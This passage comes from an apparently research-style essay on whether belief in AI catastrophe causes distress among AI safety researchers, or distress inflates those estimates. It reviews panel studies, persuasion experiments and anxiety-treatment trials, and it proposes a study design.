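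Even the one positive result is doubtful. Its p-value was 0.042, and it was no longer significant when the researchers used a method that depends less on normally distributed data. If 15 independent effects were all truly zero, at least one would come out significant, in either direction, about 54% of the time.

Earlier panels, as Fox and colleagues describe them, mostly agree. Chan and colleagues measured distress and belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories over five waves and found no effect in either direction. Liekefett and colleagues ran two panels of four waves each, one lasting two months and the other 18 months. Anxiety didn't predict later belief in either panel. Belief predicted later anxiety in the two-month panel but not in the 18-month one. The difference could be chance, or a new belief may frighten people for a few weeks and then lose its effect. A two-wave study by Heiss found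 some evidence that feeling threatened increases belief, but it used the model without random intercepts, so lasting differences between people could have produced the result.

A correlation of about 0.19 between people, with almost no effect within each person, is consistent with selection or another lasting difference between people. If catastrophe estimates followed the same pattern as conspiracy beliefs, anxious people would give somewhat higher estimates on average, but each person's estimate would barely change during a bad month.

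There are good reasons to think catastrophe estimates might behave differently from belief in conspiracy theories. Fox's team measured agreement on a five-point scale, and most participants disagreed with most of the theories throughout, so their beliefs had little room to fall. Many of the theories concern what powerful people have already done, whereas a catastrophe estimate is a forecast, often made without clear evidence. Mood may influence a vague forecast more than it influences an answer to a question about fluoride.

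The findings on whether belief causes distress are a poor match too. Some of the theories describe no threat to the people who believe them, and one, that climate change is a hoax, might even comfort people who were afraid of climate change. Expecting AI to kill one's children is a much more direct reason for distress. Fox and colleagues were surprised to find no effect of belief on distress, and suggested that people's own lives usually matter more to their mental health than abstract beliefs about society. That may be less true of people whose work focuses on the belief in question.

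### Likelihood and harm

A panel study in Hong Kong measured perceived likelihood directly. In *The relationship between risk perception, anxiety and paranoia*, So, Chau and colleagues (2024) gave 445 adults descriptions of 15 bad events and 10 neutral ones. Participants rated how likely each event was to happen to them soon, how harmful it would be, how far they could control it, and whether someone would have intended it. Three months later, 296 of them answered again.

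At the first wave, more anxious people rated the bad events as both more likely (a correlation of 0.24, after allowing for paranoia) and more harmful (0.30). Over the following three months, people who were more anxious at first came to rate the events as more harmful than their earlier ratings predicted, but not as more likely. The effect on harm disappeared once the researchers allowed for depression. The researchers had also expected a high perceived likelihood to lead to more anxiety, but it didn't. It did predict more paranoia, meaning the belief that other people intend one harm, even after they allowed for depression.

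If anxiety makes a bad outcome seem worse but not more probable, it should have little effect on estimates of the probability of human extinction, because that outcome is clearly defined. It could have more effect on estimates for "catastrophe", which is a looser term. An anxious person might count a future in which people survive but lose most of their influence as a catastrophe, while a calm person with the same expectations might not, and so give a lower number.

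The study had only two waves, so the researchers couldn't separate temporary changes from lasting differences. A lasting tendency to expect trouble could explain the link between likelihood estimates and paranoia without either causing the other. A third of the participants also dropped out. The events were misfortunes that could happen to the participants themselves, which people may judge differently from a danger to everyone.

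### AI news as a shared shock

No study of this kind appears to exist for AI safety researchers, and one would need to include a large share of the field. According to a calculation Fox's team used to plan their study, surveying 500 people seven times would give an 84% chance of detecting a standardised cross-lagged effect of 0.20. Five hundred people is almost half the estimated number of full-time posts at AI safety organisations.

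Even a panel of that size would have had trouble in 2026, because the random-intercept model removes lasting influences such as temperament, but an event during the study can still affect both variables by separate routes. At Fukushima, for example, evacuees who had heard the hydrogen explosion at the plant were more likely to have a persistently high perception of risk, even after the 2018 study allowed for their traumatic reactions. In the 2017 study by Miura and colleagues, women who had heard it were also more likely to become distressed over the following year. The explosion may have changed what people believed about the plant and separately distressed them.

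News about AI could do the same. Jacob Coxon's warning and the reports of stress at the UK AI Security Institute both appeared in September 2026. A monthly panel might include a tester at a similar institute who reads the warning, thinks Coxon probably knows things she doesn't, and raises her estimate from 25% to 35% in September. The higher estimate doesn't upset her. But her managers react to the same news by bringing forward a deadline, and after working several weekends she is exhausted and anxious in October. The panel would record a rise in her estimate followed by a rise in her distress, as the belief-first explanation predicts, even though the deadline caused her distress.

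Another researcher could show the opposite order. The headlines make him anxious in September because he worries that his employer will cut jobs. He is too busy to read the technical details until October, when he finds them convincing and raises his estimate. His anxiety would appear in the record before his higher estimate, even though it didn't influence that estimate.

If the news affected everyone equally, it would not bias the results, because the model subtracts each month's average before analysing individual deviations. But people react by different amounts. Someone who tests AI systems, has friends at Anthropic and reads the news every hour will probably change more on both measures than someone who was on holiday. People with large early changes in one variable would then tend to have large later changes in the other, which would look like a cross-lagged effect.

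Researchers could reduce this bias by asking at every wave how much AI news people had followed and how their work had changed, and then comparing people with similar answers. If a wave happened to end just before the event, they could also compare people whose estimates rose sharply afterwards with people whose estimates hardly changed. If both groups became equally distressed, the higher estimates probably weren't the reason. If distress rose mainly in the first group, the belief-first explanation would gain some support, although people in that group may also have worked the most weekends.

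## Experiments that change the belief

In a panel study, researchers have to wait for people's estimates to change, but in an experiment they can change them deliberately. If high estimates cause distress, people who hear a convincing argument that AI catastrophe is likely should become more distressed than people who don't. Because researchers randomly assign people to hear the argument or not, the two groups should be about equally anxious by temperament and have had about equally bad months. If one group ends up clearly more distressed, the argument is the likely reason.

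Such a result supports the belief-first explanation only if the argument raises the estimate and researchers measure distress separately, with questions about tension, sleep or mood that don't mention AI. If the estimate doesn't rise, unchanged distress shows only that the argument didn't persuade anyone. Several experiments have tested messages about AI risk, but none of those described here fully meets both conditions.

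### A lecture at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an argument can raise the estimate itself. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions.

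Before and after the event, people answered an anonymous poll on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They chose from seven ranges, such as 20–40%. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers for 89 of them. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. People new to the subject changed their estimates the most.

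| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study had no control group, so some of the rise could have come from answering the same question twice. Social pressure is a bigger worry, because people who have just listened to an author argue that AI will kill everyone may feel they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. Asking them again a month later would have shown whether they still believed the higher number.

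The study suggests that arguments can change people's estimates. But nobody asked the audience how they felt, so it provides no evidence on whether the people whose estimates changed became more distressed.

Adding an anxiety questionnaire would have helped, but the results would still have been hard to interpret because the audience also became more confident in their answers. Mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence too. In appraisal theory, how certain a threat seems affects emotion separately from how bad it is. A frightened listener might therefore have been reacting more to feeling more certain than to having a higher estimate.

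Respondents to the poll were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Suppose a listener puts the risk of catastrophe at 70% on that assumption and at 10% if governments intervene, and thinks there is an even chance that they will. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40%. If belief causes distress, her distress should depend on the 40%, which the poll didn't measure.

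The results for the ten self-described experts suggest that this experiment may not work on AI safety researchers. None of the ten raised their estimate, although they had room to, since people at every level of familiarity had started with similar estimates. They had probably heard the arguments before. Ten people are too few to establish much, but an experimenter who wants to raise a safety researcher's estimate will probably need new evidence, because even a good summary of familiar arguments may have no effect.

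The audience's estimates were high before Soares spoke. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, while the median was 5% when AI researchers answered a very similar question in 2023. How much people had read or heard about the arguments didn't predict their starting estimates. This seems to conflict with the link Field found between familiarity and concern among machine learning experts. But collider bias could have hidden such a link here, because someone who had read little and thought the danger was small had little reason to attend a talk about a book with that title.

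It is unclear where the newcomers' high estimates came from. They may have come from news coverage, friends, or a general feeling that the world is going badly. The last would be closer to the emotion-first explanation, but the poll didn't measure mood before or after the event.

### Headlines and forecasts

Much larger experiments have used shorter messages. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite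 real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about the same as one reader in four moving up by one point. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

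Capability ratings don't quite measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and a person can be sure that AI could kill everyone while doubting that it will. The researchers recognised this problem and added a separate question on how likely each outcome was within ten years. In their main article, they don't report whether the existential headlines changed people's ten-year estimates for catastrophe, so even the first condition is only partly met.

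Only one of the 19 outcomes was plainly emotional. In the second experiment, the researchers asked about feelings towards AI, which is a poor measure of distress, and they don't report the result in the article. Yet the University of Zurich wrote in its press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that the texts "amplified fears" of existential scenarios. Anyone who read only the release might think the experiments had shown that a belief caused fear, but the ratings that rose were about what AI can do.

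The comparison between the headline groups would have been valuable if the researchers had measured distress. Headlines about bias and job losses are also unpleasant, but they give people less reason to expect extinction. If only the existential headlines had made people anxious, it would have been less likely that the anxiety came just from reading bad news.

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to the abstract of their article, as given in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), there were 2,440 participants, and those given a closer date were generally no more concerned about losing jobs than those given a later one. Together, the three groups given dates were somewhat more concerned than the control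 group.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts hardly changed people's estimates of when jobs would disappear, so the experiment is a weak test of whether belief causes worry. Of the three forecast dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry, perhaps because participants found it more credible than a claim that AI would transform work within two years. In the risk-as-feelings account, a danger that seems closer should frighten people more, but a date can't have that effect on someone who doesn't believe it. Worry about unemployment also differs greatly from distress about extinction.

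In a third experiment, an alarming text soured readers' view of AI but did not clearly raise their fear of losing control of it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave some of their American participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. They compared readers' answers before and after reading it, using the 97 who had passed a comprehension test.

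The readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had an effect than if it had none (this ratio is called a Bayes factor). But the results were inconclusive on the survey statements closest to a belief in catastrophe, which were about losing control, such as that people may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. The team used different statements before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. If these readers had also become anxious, the experiment could not have shown that a higher catastrophe estimate was the cause.

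Experts may be even harder to move with a vivid text. One of the readings that hardly changed opinions in Field's experiment was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid and emotional picture of the near future. When Field asked what was implausible or problematic about the readings, one participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

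### Experiments that asked about feelings

Two experiments did measure emotion. In *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, a preprint, 170 Americans read a short article about either social media used only by AI agents or AI applications designed around people. The study took place shortly after the launch of Moltbook, one of the first AI-only sites. People who read about AI-only social media saw AI as more of an existential threat, mainly if they used AI tools heavily. Anxiety about AI showed a similar pattern.

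We would expect this result if the belief-first explanation is right, but also if people simply find the idea of machines conferring without humans creepy. The researchers measured only anxiety about AI, which mixes feeling with belief, and their sample was small. If they split it evenly, each group had 85 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. A comparison between heavy and light users within those groups is less reliable.

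Johanna Roniger ran a larger experiment for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. One article covered only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one began with the risks and ended with the efforts. Participants then reported what they had felt while reading, how high they thought the risk was, and how likely catastrophe was within five and ten years.

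The frightening article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of the frightening article's readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low.

Roniger concluded that fear was the main reason the frightening article raised perceived risk, which would support the emotion-first explanation. The article's lower credibility partly offset the effect. However, Roniger randomized only which article people read, not how frightened they became, so their answers would also fit a model in which the argument convinced some readers and its conclusion then frightened them.

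The articles differed in content as well as tone. Even a calm reader would have reason to give a lower estimate after learning about promising safety work than after reading only about the dangers. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, pointed out that with one article per emotion, some other property of the articles could explain the result. Roniger herself urged caution, saying she had tested too many things without strong hypotheses.

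An article about AI may also frighten people while they read it without leaving them distressed in the following weeks, just as a horror film can frighten someone badly without making them an anxious person. To detect lasting distress, the researchers would have had to ask about mood again after participants had gone home.

### When the text itself is frightening

The main difficulty with all such experiments is that an alarming text can cause fear directly. A description of a family dying in an engineered pandemic may upset a reader without changing their catastrophe estimate. If the text also contains an argument, the reader's estimate and distress may both rise, even though the higher estimate did not cause the distress.

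The size of the possible error is easy to see if we write the change in distress as a sum:

change in distress = k × change in estimate + direct effect of the text

Here k is the distress caused by each extra percentage point on the estimate, which is the effect the belief-first explanation proposes. Suppose a frightening text raises people's estimates by 6 percentage points, as the Harvard event did, and raises their anxiety by 1.5 points on a 20-point scale. Ignoring the text's direct effect on anxiety, a researcher would calculate k as 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. Suppose a calm version of the same argument also raises estimates by 6 points but raises anxiety by only 0.3. If the calm version has no direct effect on anxiety, k is 0.3 / 6 = 0.05, and the frightening text directly caused the other 1.2 points of anxiety. The first calculation would then have overestimated k by a factor of five.

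Comparing people by how much their estimates rose doesn't show whether the higher estimates caused distress. Newcomers' estimates rose most at Harvard, but even if newcomers had also become the most anxious, the talk itself might have been the cause. They were hearing the scenario more or less for the first time, so the talk may have frightened them more than it frightened people who had read the book.

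A better experiment would vary the evidence and the vividness separately. In the calm version, participants might read that forecasters examined new test results and raised their median estimate from 10% to 20%, with a short explanation of why. The vivid version would give the same figures and explanation, then describe what the catastrophe would be like for one family. A third group would read only the family's story, and a fourth would read a dull article on an unrelated topic. The table shows how distress should change compared with the fourth group.

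| Text | If only the estimate matters | If only vividness matters |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, with new evidence | Rises | No change |
| Vivid, with the same evidence | Rises by the same amount | Rises |
| Vivid, without evidence | No change | Rises |

These predictions assume that the story alone doesn't change readers' estimates, which researchers would need to check. Because the story contains no evidence, any rise in estimates would probably come from the fear it caused or from readers finding a catastrophe easier to picture. Both causes are part of the emotion-first explanation.

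Researchers would also have to check that the calm and vivid versions raise estimates by about the same amount. Some evidence suggests that a text's wording can change without changing its effect on beliefs. Hou and colleagues edited neutral articles into two versions, one of which described AI in human terms, and found little or no difference in how the two changed readers' opinions. But they didn't try to make either version frightening. In Roniger's experiment, readers found the frightening article less credible, so a vivid text could persuade people less than a calm one.

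The calm version needs a large sample. If anxiety has a standard deviation of 5 on the 20-point scale, the vivid text's effect of 1.5 points is 0.3 standard deviations, and about 175 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The calm text's effect of 0.3 points is 0.06 standard deviations, which would take about 4,400 people per group to detect with the same probability. A small study could therefore suggest that only frightening texts cause distress, even if belief also had a real effect. An argument that raised estimates by 20 points would make the effect of belief much easier to detect.

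The fright from a vivid description probably fades within days, whereas a belief can last for years, so researchers could measure the estimate and distress again after a month. A follow-up would also catch people like Paul, who wasn't troubled by his new estimate until he thought about what it meant for his children. But participants don't stop reading when the experiment ends. In Roniger's experiment, both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say that they would look for more information about AI risk. A participant who is anxious a month later may have spent that month reading alarming news, so the follow-up should also ask what participants have read.

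Researchers could also try to lower estimates by giving worried people a sound argument that catastrophe is less likely than they think. This avoids frightening anyone and is closer to what distressed people might want from the research. A kind tone can comfort people without changing their estimates, so the argument would have to be dry, and a comparison group would need an equally dry text that didn't affect their estimates. If high estimates cause distress, distress should fall more in the group whose estimates fell, and it should stay lower. If the relief lasted only an evening, as it seems to for people who repeatedly seek reassurance, the lower estimate would have done little to reduce their distress.

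## Treatments that change the emotion

Suppose Ines, whose estimate rose from 15% to 40% while her father was ill, starts taking an antidepressant for her anxiety. Two months later she is much calmer. If dread was keeping her estimate high, it should now be lower, even though nobody has given her any reason to think AI is safer. Paul raised his estimate to 40% because of the arguments. If he took the same drug, he might sleep better, but his estimate should stay at 40%.

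Treating distress is the most direct test of the emotion-first explanation because it changes the supposed cause without changing the evidence about AI. In a panel study, anxiety can coincide with bad news or lost contracts, which may also affect people's estimates. If researchers instead randomly assign people to treatment or a waiting list, and estimates fall more in the treated group, the treatment probably caused the difference. That result would support the emotion-first explanation only if the treatment didn't also involve challenging people's beliefs.

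If Ines's estimate stays at 40% after treatment relieves her dread, anxiety could still have caused it. By the time she sees the doctor, she may have defended the estimate in front of colleagues and collected a dozen arguments for it, so she may go on believing it without the dread. Treatment can show whether distress is keeping an estimate high now, but not what originally raised it.

No trial appears to have recorded estimates of AI catastrophe before and after treatment. The closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers have asked patients with anxiety disorders how likely the events they fear are to happen.

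### Social anxiety

Most of this research concerns social phobia (social anxiety disorder), an intense fear of other people's judgement. Patients tend to overestimate both how likely embarrassing events are (probability bias) and how bad they would be (cost bias).

Foa, Franklin and colleagues (1996), in *Cognitive Biases in Generalized Social Phobia*, tested patients twice, 14 weeks apart, and gave them cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in between. CBT tries to change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Before treatment, the patients rated bad social events as more likely and more severe than people without anxiety did. Both biases shrank after treatment, but only the fall in judged severity accounted for the patients' improvement. Because the team measured patients only twice, they couldn't tell whether the judgements or the anxiety changed first.

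In *Cognitive Mechanisms of Social Anxiety Reduction*, Smits, Rosenfield and colleagues (2006) collected ratings from 53 patients up to 15 times within a week. In each of three sessions, a patient gave a three-minute speech five times to an audience of four. Before each speech, patients rated from 0 to 100 how likely ten outcomes were, such as trembling, going blank or being ridiculed, and how bad each would be. Right after the speech, they rated the worst fear they had felt. By the start of the third session, the fear ratings had fallen from 68 to about 43, and the likelihood ratings from 61 to about 32.

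The team then used a cross-lagged model to see which changed first, and found effects in both directions. A probability rating 10 points higher before a speech predicted about 2.6 points more fear during it, after allowing for fear in the previous speech. Ten extra points of fear during a speech predicted a probability rating 1.9 points higher before the next one. Fear also predicted later ratings of how bad the feared outcome would be, but those ratings did not predict later fear.

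The study's abstract mentions only the effect of judged probability on fear. The reverse effect matters for the emotion-first explanation, but there are good reasons to doubt that it shows fear distorting judgement. Three of the ten outcomes were sweating, blushing and trembling, which are signs of fear, so a patient who was less afraid in her last speech is right to expect less trembling in the next. Being afraid of AI, by contrast, doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. A good speech could also lower both ratings separately, since a speaker who isn't laughed at will feel less afraid and will also have reason to think that audiences are less likely to laugh at her.

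Two later studies followed patients through CBT. In *Relationships Between Probability Estimates, Cost Estimates, and Social Anxiety During CBT* (2015), 163 patients answered questions about an imaginary speech every week for 12 weeks. Early in treatment, the judged severity of a bad outcome predicted later anxiety, while towards the end its judged probability did. *Cost and Probability Biases in Social Phobia* (Calamaras, 2014), a dissertation based on a randomised trial, found that early changes in both judgements predicted later changes in symptoms, and not the reverse. Changes in judged probability predicted the outcome of treatment better than changes in judged severity did.

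All three studies that could show which came first found that judged probability predicted later anxiety, at least at some stage. Only Smits and colleagues reported that fear also predicted later judgements of probability. The belief-first explanation therefore has somewhat better support for social anxiety. But therapists in these studies were working on the patients' beliefs, and spending the first few weeks questioning what a patient expects to happen could easily make the expectations change before the anxiety does.

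### Why cognitive therapy is an ambiguous test

*From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* gives the example of someone who overestimates the danger of flying after hearing about a plane crash. In cognitive reappraisal, a central part of CBT, this person would consider the vast number of planes that land safely, which is a good argument about probability. If a therapist used reappraisal with an AI safety researcher and her estimate of the risk of catastrophe fell from 40% to 25%, she might have lowered it because she was calmer or because the therapist had persuaded her. The result would fit both the emotion-first and the belief-first explanation.

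According to the Beck Institute's *Facilitating Reappraisal in Anxiety Disorders*, the theory behind Aaron Beck's version of CBT holds that treatment succeeds only when it makes the original threat seem smaller, whatever the method. If so, even a drug would have to change how a patient sees the threat in order to work.

A threat can seem smaller without seeming less likely, though. White and colleagues describe an influential proposal that perceived danger is roughly the probability of an event multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose a patient thinks she has a 50% chance of blushing at a party and rates the badness of blushing at 80 out of 100. The perceived danger is 0.5 × 80 = 40. A therapist could halve it by persuading her either that the chance is 25% or that the badness is only 40.

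*A comparison of cognitive and behavioral approaches for reducing cost bias* tested single sessions aimed only at people's judgments of how bad a social mishap would be. The researchers randomly assigned 61 socially anxious people to cognitive restructuring (questioning those judgments), a behavioural experiment or a writing exercise. Cognitive restructuring reduced social anxiety most, and less severe judgments accounted for its whole advantage. A session like this could test the emotion-first explanation fairly cleanly, because it lowers anxiety without disputing how likely anything is. Researchers would only need to ask for probabilities as well.

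Comparing CBT with other treatments gives a rough idea of how much its arguments contribute. *Does cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders improve threat reappraisal?* (Draheim and Anderson, 2021) combined 19 randomised trials with 1,594 participants. CBT improved judgements of threat by 1.08 standard deviations more than a waiting list did, but by only 0.37 more than other treatments did. If the trials were comparable, those other treatments must have beaten the waiting list by about 1.08 − 0.37 = 0.71 standard deviations.

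The emotion-first explanation would predict this result if those other treatments reduced anxiety without any argument about the threat. But therapists who don't practise CBT may also dispute the threat, for example by telling a frightened patient that things will probably be fine. The two figures also come from different trials, possibly with different kinds of patients, so the difference between them could be misleading.

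### Treatments that leave the belief alone

Smits and colleagues describe a study by McManus and colleagues in which patients with social phobia received cognitive therapy, medication or a placebo. Patients gave lower estimates of how likely and how bad feared social events would be after successful treatment with either medication or cognitive therapy, and the estimates fell more in patients who improved more. This is probably the best clinical evidence for the emotion-first explanation, because medication can lower anxiety without giving patients new information about what they fear.

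However, the researchers measured the patients' judgements only before and after treatment, so they couldn't show that relief came first. Patients in drug trials may also get other treatment alongside the drug. In a 2003 trial with 60 social phobia patients, those on the antidepressant fluoxetine and those on a placebo all practised facing the situations they feared. Both groups improved, and they didn't differ on measures of social phobia, so practice or simply time could explain the improvement in the fluoxetine group. If judged probability also fell in patients like these, they may have lowered it because they had faced situations they feared, such as parties, and nothing terrible had happened.

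Mindfulness training also doesn't involve arguing about beliefs. It teaches people to notice their thoughts without judging them or reacting automatically. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Internet-Based Mindfulness-Informed Stress Management for Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, tested it in 140 patients at a hospital in Wuhan. Generalised anxiety disorder involves persistent worry, so it probably resembles worry about AI more than a fear of public speaking does. All the patients received the usual medication, and 73, chosen at random, were also offered eight weekly online sessions of mindfulness and gentle exercise.

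After eight weeks, the mindfulness group's anxiety was 0.28 standard deviations lower than the medication-only group's, and three months later the difference had grown to 0.51. In a random-intercept cross-lagged model of four rounds of measurement, patients who became more mindful than usual tended to have lower anxiety at the next round, but changes in anxiety did not predict later mindfulness. The researchers called this analysis exploratory, and nearly a quarter of the follow-up measurements were missing. The comparison group had no online course, so extra attention or the expectation of getting better might explain some of the benefit.

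The trial shows that an online course can reduce anxiety without a therapist disputing the patient's beliefs. But Wang and colleagues didn't ask patients how likely they thought the events they feared were. If they had, the random assignment would have let them test the emotion-first explanation.

A trial of this size would still have been too small to reliably detect a change in catastrophe estimates. Suppose anxiety scores have a standard deviation of 5 points on the GAD-7 and treatment lowers them by 0.28 standard deviations, or 1.4 points. If each point of anxiety adds 2 percentage points to the estimate, as it did for Leila, the average estimate should fall by 2.8 percentage points. If estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. In the mindfulness group, patients with higher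 trait anxiety also improved slightly less, so a course like this might help lifelong worriers least.

Combining mindfulness with CBT makes the results ambiguous again. *Low-intensity mindfulness and cognitive–behavioral therapy for social anxiety* tested such a combination in a pilot trial. The groups differed in how much their probability ratings changed but not in how much their social anxiety did. Judged probability can evidently change without a matching change in anxiety, and the CBT exercises are a likely reason in this trial.

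Acceptance and commitment therapy teaches people to live with anxious thoughts without trying to disprove them, whereas CBT disputes them. If both relieved anxiety equally well and probability estimates fell by the same amount in both groups, relief would be the likely cause, but a fall only in the CBT group would suggest that its arguments were responsible. One trial has compared the two in 314 older adults, with up to five measurements during treatment, but it tracked how they handled their emotions, for example through acceptance or distraction, and not their probability estimates.

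Treating insomnia might be an even cleaner test, because a therapist can help a researcher keep regular hours without knowing what she works on. None of the trials described here treated insomnia. In the Wuhan trial, sleep was no better in the mindfulness group at eight weeks but was better three months later, so a study may have to wait before asking participants for a new estimate.

If emotion raises catastrophe estimates, relieving depression might lower them more than relieving anxiety would. Booth and colleagues report that people's estimates of how likely bad events are routinely correlate at 0.40 or more with depressive symptoms and at 0.30 or more with anxiety symptoms, and that the link with anxiety seems to be indirect. The small Fukushima trial that lifted people's mood can't show whether better mood lowers estimates, because the researchers didn't ask participants how likely they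 thought harm was.

The clearest evidence that changing an emotion can change an estimate comes from an experiment that provoked emotions rather than treating them. After the attacks of September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues induced fear in some Americans and anger in others. They reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) that fear raised people's estimates of the risk of terrorism and anger lowered them. But such emotions usually fade within minutes, and participants answer while the feeling is fresh, so the experiment resembles asking Ines for her p(doom) just after a frightening call from the hospital. Months of distress might affect her estimate less, because she gets used to feeling bad, or more, because she has time to notice and remember every alarming result. Distress might also raise the estimates of people who are mostly frightened and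 lower those of people who are mostly angry at AI companies.

### A programme for effective altruists

The treatment programme closest to AI safety is the CBT Lab, which Rethink Wellbeing runs for effective altruists. More than 150 people have taken part across three cohorts. Reason reports strong improvements on wellbeing measures over 12 weeks, but gives no figures and does not mention a control group or catastrophe estimates.

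Without a control group, it is hard to know how much the programme helped. Someone who normally scores 7 on the GAD-7 might join during a bad spell, when she scores 13. Even if the programme did nothing, two-thirds of the extra anxiety might wear off within 12 weeks, leaving her with a score of 9.

Adding a question about AI catastrophe to the start and end of a CBT trial would be easy, and the results could be informative because CBT's effect on a belief is ambiguous only when the therapy disputes that belief. An AI safety researcher might spend all 12 weeks on imposter syndrome and never mention AI. If her estimate fell further than those of similar researchers on a waiting list, a therapist's arguments about AI could not be the reason. She might have learned to question alarming thoughts in general and applied the habit to AI, so it would help to ask her whether she had.

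If her estimate stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret. As White and colleagues note, one study found that people with social phobia overestimated the probability of bad social events but not of other bad events. Relief from imposter syndrome might not change her AI estimate, even if fear of AI was raising it.

### Fears that experience cannot disprove

Exposure therapy depends on people with social anxiety being able to find out that their predictions were wrong. The study protocol *Does prediction error during exposure relate to clinical outcomes* describes a plan to use smartphones to record what patients expect to happen in a feared situation and what actually happens. The researchers expect symptoms to improve more after outcomes that are less bad than the patient predicted. A patient who thinks there is a 50% chance that an audience will ridicule her at each speech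 should expect to get through 15 speeches without ridicule only about once in 33,000 attempts. After a week like the one in the speech study, she would find it very hard to keep believing that estimate.

A year without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence about AI. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% over the next 40 years, spread evenly at one percentage point a year. If the first year passes safely, her estimate for the remaining 39 years should fall only to 39/99, or about 39.4%. She might reasonably raise it again the same week if a new system is more capable than she expected.

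Treatment is probably less likely to lower a catastrophe estimate than to lower a patient's fear of ridicule. When a drug makes someone with social anxiety calmer, he may go to more parties and learn that they usually go well. His estimate of the chance of ridicule would then fall because of evidence he could collect only once he felt better. An AI safety researcher who feels calmer can't run a similar check. The falls in judged probability during drug treatment may therefore overstate how much relief alone would lower her estimate. On the other hand, if fear raises a catastrophe estimate, there are no repeated outcomes to correct it, so fear might have more influence on it to begin with.

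CBT may improve judgements of threat more when patients can quickly find out whether their fears are justified. Draheim and Anderson found that it improved these judgements by 1.06 standard deviations in trials on panic disorder, 0.60 in social anxiety and only 0.35 in generalised anxiety. Someone who fears that a racing heart means a heart attack can learn within minutes that it doesn't, whereas someone who worries about how her children's lives will turn out may have to wait decades. But the trials may also have differed in other ways, such as how often they compared CBT with a waiting list rather than another treatment.

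Therapists also usually have good reason to think a patient's estimate is too high, because audiences rarely ridicule speakers and planes rarely crash. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophe. If a researcher's estimate fell from 40% to 25% after treatment, that would be evidence that distress had been raising it, but 25% would not necessarily be more accurate.

The other half of the calculation, how bad the outcome would be, is even harder to treat in the case of AI catastrophe. A therapist can often persuade someone that blushing in public is survivable, but can't honestly say the same of human extinction. Someone like Paul would have to find relief in other ways, such as doing something useful about the catastrophe or picturing it less often, as the researcher who stopped reading *The Precipice* at bedtime probably did.

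## A study design that could separate the explanations

No study appears to have measured AI safety researchers before they entered the field, followed them month by month and treated their distress. The design proposed here would do all three by linking a study of applicants, a monthly panel and a treatment trial, in which many of the same people would answer the same questions. It is based on evidence about AI, radiation, conspiracy beliefs and anxiety disorders, and nobody seems to have planned or funded it.

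### Applicants before they join

Most researchers enter AI safety through fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If every programme accepted 3% of applicants, there would be about 67,000 applications for 2,000 places, though from far fewer people, since many apply to several programmes.

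A research team would send a questionnaire to everyone who applies to a few large programmes, just after the deadline. It would measure each applicant's trait anxiety, current distress, catastrophe estimate and how much they had already read about AI risk. The team would repeat it after six months and once a year for three years, whether or not the applicant got a place. The team would have to be independent of the programmes and promise never to show them the answers, because applicants who want a place have good reason to describe themselves as calm.

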